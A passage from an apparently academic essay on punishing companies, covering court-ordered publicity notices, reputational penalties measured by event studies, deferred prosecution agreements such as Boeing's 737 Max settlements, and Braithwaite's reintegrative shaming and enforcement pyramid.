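Publicity can most obviously hurt a company by driving away its customers. Fisse thought this was a poor reason to use it, because a court that wants to take money from a company can impose a fine. The court knows how large a fine is, and the state can spend it on enforcement or on compensating victims. Publicity also could not get round politicians who refuse to allow large fines, since they would refuse to allow equally costly publicity.

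Fisse wanted publicity to do two things that a fine does badly. It could lower a company's prestige, which its managers may value for more than the sales it brings. He wrote that "even the wealthy may wilt from social disapproval". It could also lead the government to intervene, for example by inspecting the company more often or appointing an official to run part of it. Managers resent such intervention even when it costs them little.

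People can dislike a company and still buy what it makes. Fisse therefore thought that a notice should describe the company's wrongdoing without discouraging anyone from buying its products. If a soap maker breaks safety laws in a factory, readers should think less of the company but have no reason to stop buying its soap. If the soap itself is dangerous, a warning on the packet would protect customers better than a newspaper notice.

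He admitted that such notices would be hard to write. Advertisers try to be simple and emotional and to tell people exactly what to do, but a court notice is a dry account of a conviction, and "respect this company less" is a strange instruction. Readers may even sympathise with a company that took reasonable care but was convicted because one employee disobeyed.

Fisse's solution was to aim the notice at executives, politicians and other influential people, who would understand the offence better than the general public. An official body would write it and the court would approve it. The company would pay a fine and also pay to publish the notice in the business press. The notice would explain the offence and the purpose of the law, make clear that the company deserved less respect, and report what it was doing to prevent a repeat. Fisse also suggested a "Corporation Gazette" that companies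 and their directors would have to subscribe to.

This plan aims to deter companies by condemning them, but a notice that only executives read would do little for the victims. If the purpose of punishment is to denounce the crime to the public, as Wringe thinks, the people downstream need to see the notice too.

### What executives said hurt

Fisse and the criminologist John Braithwaite later tested Fisse's ideas about prestige in *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983). They studied 17 large transnational companies that had gone through publicity crises over alleged harmful conduct, relying mainly on interviews with people from the companies, union officials, regulators, competitors and activists.

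Only a few of the crises did financial damage, but executives still described the crises as harmful, citing the company's loss of prestige and their own, lower morale, distraction from their work, and humiliation in the witness box. Every company made at least one worthwhile reform, though many made only piecemeal changes. Courts had convicted only five of the companies.

These findings support Fisse's claim that prestige matters to managers separately from money. Executives may have exaggerated their shame because it sounds better than worrying about profits, but that would not easily explain the reforms. The study had no comparison group, however, so some of the companies might have reformed without the publicity. They had also faced intense press coverage and public hearings, and a single newspaper notice would probably hurt much less.

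### How an order works

Fisse and Braithwaite recommended that courts be able to order publicity as a sentence, and several legal systems now allow this. The American rule is in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Recommended Conditions of Probation* (2013), part of a set of rules on probation for organisations that took effect in November 1991. British courts have had the power since February 2010 under section 10 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. The Australian state of New South Wales has a broad version in its *Protection of the Environment Operations Act 1997*.

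| | United States | United Kingdom | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences covered | Federal crimes by organisations | Corporate manslaughter, called corporate homicide in Scotland | Environmental offences |
| What the organisation announces | The offence, the conviction, the punishment and its plans to prevent a repeat | The conviction, details of the offence, the fine and any order to put things right | The offence, its consequences and any other orders |
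| Who controls the notice | The court | The court, after considering what both sides and any relevant regulators think | The court |
| Where it appears | In whatever media the court chooses | Wherever the court chooses, such as a newspaper or the company's website | Often in newspapers, and sometimes in an annual report |
| Who pays | The organisation | The organisation | The offender |

A British company that ignores a publicity order commits a further offence and can be fined. In New South Wales, the prosecutor can publish the notice instead and recover the cost from the offender.

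Fisse recorded the exact terms of only a few orders, and one of them is much older than these laws. During the Second World War, Australia controlled the price of many goods, and the Black Marketing Act 1942 required businesses convicted of profiteering to display notices for at least three months. In March 1945 a court in Adelaide convicted All Cars Limited of selling a second-hand car for about £76 more than the legal maximum.

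The magistrate decided the wording, size and position of the notice. The company had to put up one copy beside its main entrance and another inside, next to an office door, and leave them there for six months. The heading, "Black Marketing Act, 1942", had to be in two-inch type. The text below it had to be the size of the capital letters on a typewriter like the Remington in the courtroom. It gave the date and the court, and stated that All Cars had been convicted of black marketing and how much it had overcharged.

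A customer who read this notice could hardly think that All Cars had paid for permission to overcharge, because it called the sale an offence and did not mention a fine. But people would have had to walk up to the door to read the details, and most who did were probably thinking of buying a car. By Fisse's later standards, the notice was therefore likely to reduce the company's sales, and it gave no sign of what All Cars would do differently.

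### Who receives the orders

Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017) lists 24 companies that British courts had sentenced for corporate manslaughter by May 2017. Seven received publicity orders. Three others could not have received one because the deaths happened before the power to make these orders came into force, so courts made orders in a third of the cases where they could. The original guidelines, the Sentencing Guidelines Council's *Corporate Manslaughter and Health and Safety Offences Causing Death*, intended more frequent use and advised judges to make an order in ordinary cases. The prosecution would draft the notice and the judge would approve it.

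The first publicity order, in 2013, was against Prince's Sporting Club, after an 11-year-old girl fell from an inflatable banana boat and the boat towing it hit and killed her. The club had already stopped trading, and its fine of £134,579 took everything it had left, so the order could not damage its future reputation. The publicity could still warn other companies and inform the public that a crime had caused the girl's death.

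Publicity may be especially useful when a company can't pay much. In 2014 a court fined Mobile Sweepers (Reading) Ltd £8,000 after a road-sweeping truck crushed an employee who was repairing it. The company had assets of only about £12,000, and the judge explained that a larger business might have paid close to £1 million. Anyone who saw only the £8,000 fine might conclude that the court thought little of the man's life. The court also made a publicity order, so people could at least learn that the company had committed manslaughter.

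Most of the seven companies were small. The largest company on the list, CAV Aerospace, had an annual turnover of more than £73 million but received no publicity order, and the judge did not explain why. Fisse had recommended almost the opposite, because he thought publicity was most useful against large companies and usually unnecessary against small ones. The pattern partly reflects which companies are convicted. Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, found that the typical offender resembled the first company convicted under the Act, which had eight employees and later went out of business. Judges may also see little need for a notice when the press is already reporting the case.

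American courts seem to use their power to order publicity only occasionally. Courts in New South Wales use theirs much more readily, perhaps because polluters there are often businesses that are still operating and have neighbours who want to know what happened.

### Companies that answer back

A company can buy advertisements to defend itself, unlike a thief made to stand outside a post office with a sign. Fisse described how the publicist Carl Byoir defended the A & P grocery chain when the American government threatened it with an antitrust suit. Byoir bought full-page advertisements, put leaflets in customers' shopping bags and claimed that the government's action would raise food prices. In other campaigns he set up groups that looked independent and had them spread his clients' message.

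A company that answers a publicity order with publicity of its own has an advantage over the court, because it only needs people to keep buying and thinking as before. It can also use slogans that would embarrass a court. If the company spends heavily on its reply, the order costs it money, much as a fine would, and may not lower its prestige at all.

Fisse doubted that the state should stop a convicted company from criticising the law or its own conviction. He suggested using the company's wish to defend itself. If the notice reports whether the company has fixed the problem, its most persuasive reply is that it has, which it can honestly say only after doing the work. As a more modest protection, the British guidelines suggested that courts require any comment by the company to be clearly separate from the official notice, so that readers would not mistake the company's excuses for the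 court's findings.

### Shaming by investors

Investors can shame a company without a court. *Shaming in Corporate Law* (Skeel, 2001) discusses a full-page advertisement that the shareholder activist Robert Monks placed in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1992, which called the directors of the retailer Sears "non-performing assets". CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, published lists of companies it considered poor performers.

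Directors of large companies are good targets for shame because many of them know one another and sit on several boards. They belong to the kind of close community that Toni Massaro thought most American offenders lacked. Monks's advertisement also singled out the directors. Fisse had thought a court notice should not do this automatically, because unconvicted directors would have no chance to defend themselves.

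But investors like CalPERS were complaining about poor returns. A company that made good profits by dumping waste would have had little to fear from CalPERS's list. Such shaming can change how directors behave, but it blames them for managing badly rather than for doing wrong.

### How to measure a lost reputation

Executives can describe a loss of prestige, but economists usually want to know what it cost. They estimate this with an event study, which compares how a company's shares moved when bad news came out with how they would normally have moved that day. Write *R* for the return on the company's shares and *M* for the return on the whole market. Past prices give two numbers, *α* and *β*, that describe how the shares usually move with the market. The abnormal return is then

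*A* = *R* − (*α* + *βM*).

Suppose a company worth $1 billion owns the factory, and its shares normally rise and fall exactly with the market. On the day a newspaper reveals the dumping, the market falls by 1% and the shares fall by 6%. The abnormal return is −5%, a loss of $50 million.

Much of the market value a company loses after an offence may have nothing to do with reputation. If a company loses $50 million in value, and investors expect it to pay a $30 million fine and $15 million to clean up a river, only the remaining $5 million is the reputational penalty, the value it loses because others trust it less.

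Since the reputational penalty is what is left over, it includes every mistake in the other figures. If investors expect a larger fine than the researcher assumes, the difference will look like lost trust. The factory will also have to pay for proper waste treatment, which lowers its profits even if everyone trusts it as much as before. And if rumours had already pushed the share price down, a study of one day's price change will miss part of the loss.

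In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that the American securities regulator had acted against for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. For every dollar that false accounts had added to its value, a company lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the extra loss and damage to reputation for $2.71.

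The reputational penalty was about 7.5 times as large as the legal ones. Losing the inflated part of its value was not a penalty, because the company was never worth that much. Karpoff and colleagues attributed the reputational loss to lower sales and to the higher borrowing and contracting costs that a distrusted company faces.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that the reputational loss to firms penalised by British financial regulators was, on average, nearly nine times the fine. The regulators usually said nothing in public until they had decided on a penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the exact fine together. This made the cases simpler to study than American accounting frauds, where news often comes out gradually through a suspicious announcement, an investigation, lawsuits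 and a settlement.

### Who was harmed

Armour and colleagues found these losses only when a company had harmed its customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, the announcement did not lower the share price and may have raised it slightly. One possible reason for a rise is that investors had expected a larger fine or were glad the matter was over.

Environmental offences follow a similar pattern. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly reported in 2005 that American companies lost value when news of their violations came out, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. That left little or nothing to attribute to reputation, as Khanna had suspected of polluters.

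This matters for how large a fine should be. If *r* is the reputational penalty and it follows only when the company is caught, Becker's condition for deterrence becomes

*p* × (*f* + *r*) > *Y*.

Deterring the polluting factory in the earlier example took a total penalty of more than $40 million. A company that cheated its customers, with the same gain and the same chance of being caught, might lose $30 million from damage to its reputation, so a fine slightly above $10 million would deter it. The polluter's reputation suffers almost no damage, so nearly all of its penalty has to come from the fine. A state that fines both companies equally will either punish the cheat more than deterrence requires or let the polluter dump at a profit.

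### Whether a falling share price condemns anyone

An investor who sells a company's shares after an offence need not blame anybody, though people often say that the market punished the company. She may expect lower profits, as she would after a fire at the company's warehouse. Similarly, a customer whose bank overcharged him may change banks just to avoid being overcharged again.

Some customers do leave in disgust, and investors who foresee this will lower the share price. The fall is then evidence that customers condemn the company, though the investors themselves are only estimating how many will leave. An event study can't separate disgusted customers from cautious ones, because losing either reduces profits.

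Companies seem to lose more reputation for cheating customers than for harming outsiders, which suggests that most of the loss comes from caution about dealing with the company. The reputational penalty seems to be much larger for overstating profits than for poisoning a river, although poisoning a river is usually a more serious wrong. If share prices measured blame, the loss should depend more on how wrong the conduct was than on whether the victims did business with the company.

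A defender of market punishment could reply that the public condemns polluters too, but can't always show it by buying elsewhere. A factory that sells chemicals to other factories has no ordinary customers to lose, however much people despise it. This is plausible, and it also supports publicity orders. Because markets do little to punish polluters, the state has more reason to publicize what they did. Fisse and Braithwaite's interviews suggest that managers may care about such publicity even if the share price doesn't move.

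### Naming companies before anyone has proved anything

Most bad publicity, unlike a publicity order, doesn't follow a conviction. Twelve of the 17 companies that Fisse and Braithwaite studied had no conviction but still reformed. So regulators can achieve a great deal by announcing an accusation, which costs much less than proving it. In 1968 an American appeals court considered a press release in which the Federal Trade Commission accused a career school of misleading advertising. The court had no doubt that such a release caused "a substantial tarnishing of the name, reputation, and status" of the business.

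In February 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, proposed to name firms under investigation whenever it judged that this would serve the public interest. Its existing policy was to name them only in exceptional circumstances. It argued that early announcements would encourage witnesses to come forward and show other firms what conduct worried it.

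Firms, trade bodies and government ministers objected that an investigation might find nothing wrong. In November 2024 the regulator offered to consider the harm to the firm and to give it ten business days' notice instead of one. The opposition continued, and in March 2025 the regulator abandoned the public interest test for the firms it supervises. It still planned to confirm investigations that others had already made public, to name firms suspected of operating without permission, and to publish more about other investigations without naming anyone.

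The objection is especially strong for anyone who thinks punishment should condemn. Condemnation has to be true and deserved, as Primoratz argued, and at the start of an investigation the regulator doesn't know whether condemning the company would be either. The regulator could truthfully say that it was condemning nobody, but customers might still leave.

Investors would probably react less to an investigation than to a proven offence, because they know that some investigations end without a penalty. If the regulator cleared the firm, its share price might recover, but customers who had moved to another bank might not come back. That loss is much harder to reverse than a fine, which can be refunded if a court overturns it.

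## Deferred prosecution agreements and the stigma of conviction

Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a criminal charge against a company, suspend it, and drop it if the company keeps agreed terms for a few years. By the time it signs, the company has usually admitted what it did, unlike a firm that a regulator names at the start of an investigation, before proving anything. But it still avoids a conviction. Bourjaily (2015), in *DPA DOA*, called these agreements the default way of enforcing American federal criminal law against companies. Their wide use is awkward for anyone who thinks a fine needs a verdict to make its blame clear.

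### How an agreement runs

A typical American case goes through six steps.

1. A company discovers that its employees may have broken the law. It may report this to prosecutors, or they may hear of it from somebody else.
2. The company's lawyers investigate, interview employees and hand over documents. Prosecutors count this cooperation in its favour.
3. The two sides negotiate a statement of facts describing the crime. The company accepts that the statement is true and promises not to contradict it in public.
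4. Prosecutors file the charge and the agreement in court on the same day, and the case stops there.
5. The company pays a penalty, and often compensation. It also improves its compliance programme, meaning the rules, training and checks that are supposed to prevent crime, sometimes under an outside monitor.
6. After about three years, prosecutors decide whether the company kept its promises. If it did, they ask the judge to dismiss the charge. If it didn't, they can prosecute and use its own admissions as evidence.

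Prosecutors can also choose a milder or a harsher outcome.

| Outcome | Criminal charge in court? | Company admits the facts? | Conviction? | Role of an American judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declination | No | Usually not formally | No | None |
| Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | Usually not | Usually | No | Usually none |
| DPA | Yes, but suspended | Usually | No, if the company keeps the terms | Very limited |
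| Guilty plea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can reject the deal |

England and Wales adopted DPAs under the Crime and Courts Act 2013 but gave judges much more control. The prosecutor must first ask a judge, in private, whether an agreement is likely to be in the interests of justice and whether the proposed terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. Once the two sides have settled the terms, the judge applies the test again and must give reasons in open court for any approval.

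In 2017 Sir Brian Leveson approved a deferred prosecution agreement under which Rolls-Royce paid about £497 million over bribery in several countries. His published judgment described the crimes at length. He admitted that when he first read the papers, he wondered which company would ever be tried if Rolls-Royce wasn't. A reader would not think the company had bought permission to bribe people, but might share Leveson's first reaction.

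### Arthur Andersen and the fear of conviction

American prosecutors made a few such agreements with companies in the 1990s and began to rely on them after the case of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey 2003) recounts how prosecutors investigated the firm for destroying Enron documents and, when plea talks broke down, charged it with one count of obstructing justice.

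A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. Its fine was only $500,000, but American rules bar a convicted felon from auditing public companies, so the firm gave up that work within months. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, and most of them had nothing to do with Enron. The firm had almost ceased to exist by 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not made clear to jurors that they could convict only if people at the firm had known they were doing wrong.

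The Andersen case is weaker evidence than it seems that a conviction can hurt a company far more than a fine does, because part of the damage came before the verdict, when clients were already leaving. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes Buell, the former Andersen prosecutor, describing the firm as already gravely wounded by its links to Enron. Another part came from the ban on auditing, a form of hard treatment that the law attaches to a conviction. If a legislature removed the ban, or let regulators decide case by case, courts could condemn an accounting firm without automatically closing it.

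Prosecutors took the broader lesson that a conviction might destroy any large company. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested this using law professor Brandon Garrett's database of corporate convictions. He found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. He concluded that prosecutors should seek more convictions and keep DPAs for extraordinary circumstances, since they can obtain compliance programmes just as well through convictions.

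Prosecutors choose which companies to convict, which weakens this evidence. If they offered DPAs to fragile companies and insisted on guilty pleas from sturdy ones, the convicted companies would survive even if conviction were very dangerous. A study of public companies would also leave out Andersen, the partnership whose collapse caused the alarm. Markoff's finding is still good evidence against the general claim that conviction puts companies out of business, but it is weaker evidence about auditors, banks and others that can't operate without a licence.

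Buell thinks prosecutors must sometimes accept the risk. He argues that companies fear criminal liability because of the damage to their reputation, and that the threat would not be credible if prosecutors would never inflict that damage. He also points out that BP and Siemens survived their convictions.

### Whether settlements remove the blame

David Uhlmann, who once ran the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, made the expressive case against these agreements in *Deferred Prosecution and Non-Prosecution Agreements and the Erosion of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2013). The paper begins with the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 miners. Safety officials found more than 300 violations and blamed the explosion on the unlawful practices of the mine's owner, Massey Energy. The company that had since bought Massey received a $209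 million non-prosecution agreement, and neither company was convicted.

Uhlmann thinks that a criminal case should express society's condemnation and that a deferred prosecution agreement removes that condemnation. Uhlmann would allow these agreements only for less serious violations that have no civil remedy, and perhaps in the rare case where prosecutors can show that a conviction would do unacceptable harm to innocent people.

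Prosecutors can still condemn the individuals responsible. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate safety standards, and he spent a year in prison. But Garrett found that only 104 of the 306 DPAs and NPAs that companies signed between 2001 and 2014, about a third, came with charges against any officer or employee. In the other cases, the company usually paid and no court blamed anyone.

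Some companies were probably at fault in ways that no single employee was, as in Buell's example of the delivery firm that hurries its drivers. Blaming the company matters most in those cases, so a settlement without a conviction is hardest to defend there on expressive grounds.

Defenders of DPAs usually point to their results. *In Defense of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* attributes prosecutors' reluctance to indict companies to collateral consequences, the harm that a charge or conviction causes apart from the sentence. Workers may lose their jobs, and a company that sells to the government may lose its contracts. *Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, a reply to Garrett in the online edition of the *Virginia Law Review*, explains that in return companies accept, among other things, very large fines, elaborate promises and a period of supervision much like probation. An agreement can also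 start reforms years before a trial would have ended.

Uhlmann and the defenders may both be right, since a settlement could reform a company without condemning it. Boeing's agreements are a good test of the claim that settlements reform companies.

### Boeing's first agreement

Two Boeing 737 Max crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both planes had a new automated flight-control system called MCAS. Boeing employees had deceived the group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots would need, and the group left MCAS out of its report. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one employee had emailed the group in January 2017 asking it to delete the reference to MCAS.

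On 7 January 2021 prosecutors both charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Most readers would have seen only the total of $2.5 billion, as reported in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge* (Levin, 2021). The *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), which replaced the first agreement and added further payments, gives the breakdown.

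| | 2021 agreement | New money in the 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1,770 million | None |
| Compliance, quality and safety programmes | No fixed sum | At least $455 million |
| Total | $2,513.6 million | $1,143.1 million |

Less than a tenth of what Boeing agreed to pay under its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement was a penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines that had bought the 737 MAX, and paying compensation ordinarily implies less blame than paying a fine.

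The penalty was also small as a deterrent. When Boeing later agreed to plead guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that the company accepted it had gained $243.6 million from the offence, the same amount as the 2021 penalty. By Becker's condition, a fine equal to the gain deters a company only if the company is certain to be caught. The two penalties together come to $487.2 million, twice the gain, and would deter if the chance of being caught were above one half. This calculation leaves out compensation and lost sales, which cost Boeing far more than the fines.

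Many relatives learned of the agreement only after it was signed. In 2020 the Justice Department had told a representative of the Ethiopian victims' families that it was not investigating Boeing, and later apologised for what it called a miscommunication. American law gives crime victims a right to confer with prosecutors, but the Department did not think the families qualified, because Boeing was charged with conspiring to deceive a regulator. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that they did qualify, because the conspiracy had directly harmed them.

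Although that ruling connected the crime to the deaths, the charge did not, so even a conviction would have condemned Boeing for defrauding the government rather than for killing anyone.

### The breach and the rejected plea

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. On 14 May 2024 prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud.

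By their account, the DPA had mixed results. Boeing had appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020 and had changed how it communicated with regulators, but it had not extended its anti-fraud programme far enough into its factories. In its own assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing identified a risk from out-of-sequence work, in which mechanics have to go back and fix or finish an earlier step. Senior executives still prioritised moving planes through the factory over reducing this work, and the compliance department took no part in the assessments. The DPA had changed the part of the company that committed the original fraud more than the company as a whole.

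In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The plea would have given the families a conviction, though many of them opposed its terms. O'Connor rejected it in *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024) for two reasons, both concerning the independent monitor who would supervise Boeing. Prosecutors had promised to choose the monitor in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion, and O'Connor did not believe they would ignore race. The plea also gave the court no part in choosing the monitor and prevented it from making Boeing follow the monitor's advice as a condition of probation. He thought the court needed to step in after three years of supervision by prosecutors had failed.

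### The second agreement

The next deal gave the court a smaller role and spared Boeing a conviction. On 29 May 2025 the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing instead of having an independent monitor. It could count money spent since July 2024 toward the $455 million for compliance, quality and safety. Prosecutors also agreed not to pursue the case even if O'Connor refused to dismiss it, provided Boeing kept to the terms.

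Washington Legal Foundation (2025) called an NPA the best result a company can hope for unless prosecutors decline the case. Javier de Luis, whose sister died in Ethiopia, made the same point from the families' side in a statement printed by the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). He thought the message to other companies was, "Even if you kill them, just pay a small fine and move on." His objection is nearly the same as Kahan's complaint about fines, though he was not defending a theory of punishment.

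Other families disagreed. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports Boeing's claim that more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it. They had good reasons to want the matter finished, including about $1.28 million for each victim's estate, an equal share of the $444.5 million. The deal also required Boeing's board to meet with any families who wished to attend, with at least four-fifths of the directors there in person, to discuss the company's conduct and its effect on them. That meeting is closer to Duff's idea of punishment as mediation than anything a criminal fine would have produced.

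The families who objected told O'Connor that the deal was designed to evade his review, that Boeing's promises were unenforceable, that nobody independent would supervise the company, that the fine was below the legal maximum, and that the payments let Boeing buy its way out of a conviction. They also rejected the prosecutors' claim that a jury might acquit.

O'Connor agreed with much of this in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He called the supposed risk of acquittal "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the charge. Prosecutors had pointed out that a jury acquitted one of Boeing's technical pilots. O'Connor replied that the pilot had defended himself as a scapegoat for the company's culture, which was the subject of the case against Boeing.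 He also thought the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

On 6 November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge anyway. Binding precedent did not let him refuse just because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. It was enough that they had given reasons, consulted the families and shown no bad faith. Oddly, he had almost no power to reject a deal that let Boeing avoid conviction, even though he had broad power to reject the plea deal, which would have convicted it.

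The families asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, to intervene. On 31 March 2026, three judges unanimously refused in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). They held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement, that prosecutors had consulted the families properly in 2025, and that the court had no jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal served the public interest. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had turned them away in 2023 for coming too early and was now turning them away for coming too late.

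The families asked the full court to reconsider, but it declined, as Curley (2026) reported on 26 May in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Payments from the second victims' fund were then due to reach the families, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. Boeing's obligations run until at least mid-2027, and prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks them.

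### Easier settlements and a corporate pardon

American policy has since moved further from conviction. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless the case has aggravating features such as especially serious harm. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can usually expect an NPA, no monitor and a fine up to 75% lower. In March 2026 the Department adopted a similar policy for nearly all its corporate criminal cases, with an exception for antitrust.

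Britain also encourages companies to report themselves. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, announced that it would normally invite companies that do so promptly and cooperate to negotiate a DPA. A judge must still approve the agreement.

These policies have a sensible purpose. Coffee thought corporate crime often goes undetected, and a company that confesses raises the chance of detection at no cost to the police. In Becker's terms, the state accepts a lower *f* to get a higher *p*. The bargain is harder to justify on expressive grounds, since reporting a crime doesn't make it less wrong. A court can still convict a burglar who confesses, while giving him a shorter sentence.

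A pardon raises the opposite problem, because it comes after a court has condemned the offender. In 2024 HDR Global Trading, which owned the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, pleaded guilty to violating an American law against money laundering, and in January 2025 a judge fined it $100 million. President Trump pardoned the company that March, apparently the first time a president had pardoned a corporation. A pardon forgives an offence without finding that the conviction was mistaken. But Feinberg thought that punishment, among other things, makes clear that those in power did not approve of the act, and a president who forgives a company two months after its sentence leaves that in doubt.

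### Admission without a conviction

Boeing has admitted the facts, admitted that they amount to a crime, and promised not to contradict these admissions in public. A defender of the agreement could say that a guilty plea would have given the public nothing more, since a company that pleads guilty doesn't go through a trial either. The statement of facts may even be more informative than a verdict, because a jury announces only whether the defendant is guilty.

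This is a fair point about information, but condemnation requires someone to judge the offender, and it is hard to find anyone who does so in an American settlement. The company and the prosecutors negotiate the wording. The prosecutors then promise to drop the case, and the judge can't refuse. An admission given to avoid a conviction is also weak evidence that the company accepts the blame. In January 2023, two years after admitting to the conspiracy, Boeing pleaded not guilty to it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Its lawyers may have regarded the plea as a formality that kept the DPA in force, but relatives of the dead could reasonably take it differently.

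A negotiated statement may also be wrong, because nobody tests it as a trial would. In 2017 Tesco's British supermarket business accepted a DPA for false accounting and agreed to pay a £129 million penalty. The company's admissions implied that some of its executives had been dishonest. Yet when prosecutors tried two of them, the judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence, and prosecutors then abandoned the case against a third. If condemnation has to be true and deserved, as Primoratz holds, it is unclear whether Tesco's admissions can justify it, since the company had strong financial reasons to make them and the later trial failed to support them.

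A judge's public reasons can supply some of the condemnation that a conviction would have carried. Leveson's judgment on Rolls-Royce did this by design. O'Connor did it too, although American law did not require it, when he wrote in a 2023 ruling that Boeing's crime could properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in the country's history. He had the authority to make that judgment, and he publicly blamed the company for the deaths, which the fraud charge never did. But the ruling denied the families' request to set the first agreement aside, and few people outside the case will have read it.

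## Reintegrative shaming and the enforcement pyramid

O'Connor could blame Boeing in a ruling and move on to his next case. But an inspector who finds waste leaking from a factory has to tell the managers they have done wrong and then keep working with them, because she will be back next year. John Braithwaite's theory of reintegrative shaming, which grew partly out of his research with Fisse on companies in publicity crises, explains how she might do both.

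Braithwaite set out the theory of reintegrative shaming in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). He used "shaming" for every kind of social disapproval, not only the signs and bumper stickers that some American judges order. In reintegrative shaming, people condemn the act but treat the offender with respect, and they end their disapproval with some form of forgiveness. Braithwaite writes in *Shame and Pride Management* that this lets offenders see themselves as good people who have done a bad act. In stigmatising shaming, people treat the offender with contempt, label him a thief or a cheat, and never take the label back. Braithwaite predicted that reintegrative shaming reduces offending and stigmatising shaming increases it.

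Murphy and Harris (2007), in *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, describe several ways shaming could affect reoffending. People fear disapproval, and it can also strengthen their own sense that the act was wrong. Someone who is ashamed but still respected can admit what he did, while someone who feels humiliated is more likely to get angry with his accusers. An outcast also has a reason to join other people who reject the rule, and they can teach him excuses and methods. Firms can similarly share advice on how to resist a hostile regulator.

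Toni Massaro argued that shaming needs close communities. Braithwaite agreed that such communities make shaming more effective but didn't think cities rule it out. Tokyo had little crime, and crime fell in the Victorian era while cities grew quickly.

### One factory on the pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) applied similar ideas to how governments regulate businesses. In interviews, Braithwaite had found that most managers care about both money and doing right, and that either concern may win at different times. Managers who are thinking about money will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but a regulator who mostly punishes will insult managers who were trying to obey. An American nursing-home administrator complained that one agency's nurses "always assume the worst".

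Ayres and Braithwaite proposed the enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to harsher sanctions only if persuasion fails. It follows a strategy from game theory called tit-for-tat, which the political scientist John Scholz had applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes the firm, and forgives it once it cooperates again.

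An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a firm gains 3 a year when it and the inspector cooperate. If it cheats, it gains 5 that year, but the inspector then punishes it and it gains only 1 in each later year. Over ten years, the firm gains 30 by cooperating and 14 by cheating (5 + 9 × 1). A firm that expects to meet the inspector only once does better by cheating.

Suppose a factory is leaking toxic waste into a river because its manager won't spend $2 million on a new filter. The table uses the six steps from Ayres and Braithwaite's main example, but the dollar amounts are invented.

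| Step | Cost to the factory | What the regulator conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The filter | The leak is wrong, and she trusts the manager to stop it |
| Warning letter | The filter and some legal fees | The manager has broken his word, and she is prepared to go further |
| Civil penalty | The filter and $500,000 | The factory broke the law after fair warning |
| Criminal prosecution | The filter, a $5 million fine and a conviction | The company is to blame for a crime |
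| Temporary closure | The filter and $10 million in lost sales | The factory can't operate until it changes |
| Permanent loss of licence | The whole business | The company is unfit to run a factory |

The regulator moves up the enforcement pyramid when the manager refuses to act or breaks a promise. If the manager orders the required filter after the warning letter, the regulator moves back down and treats him at the next inspection as someone who obeys the law. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom.

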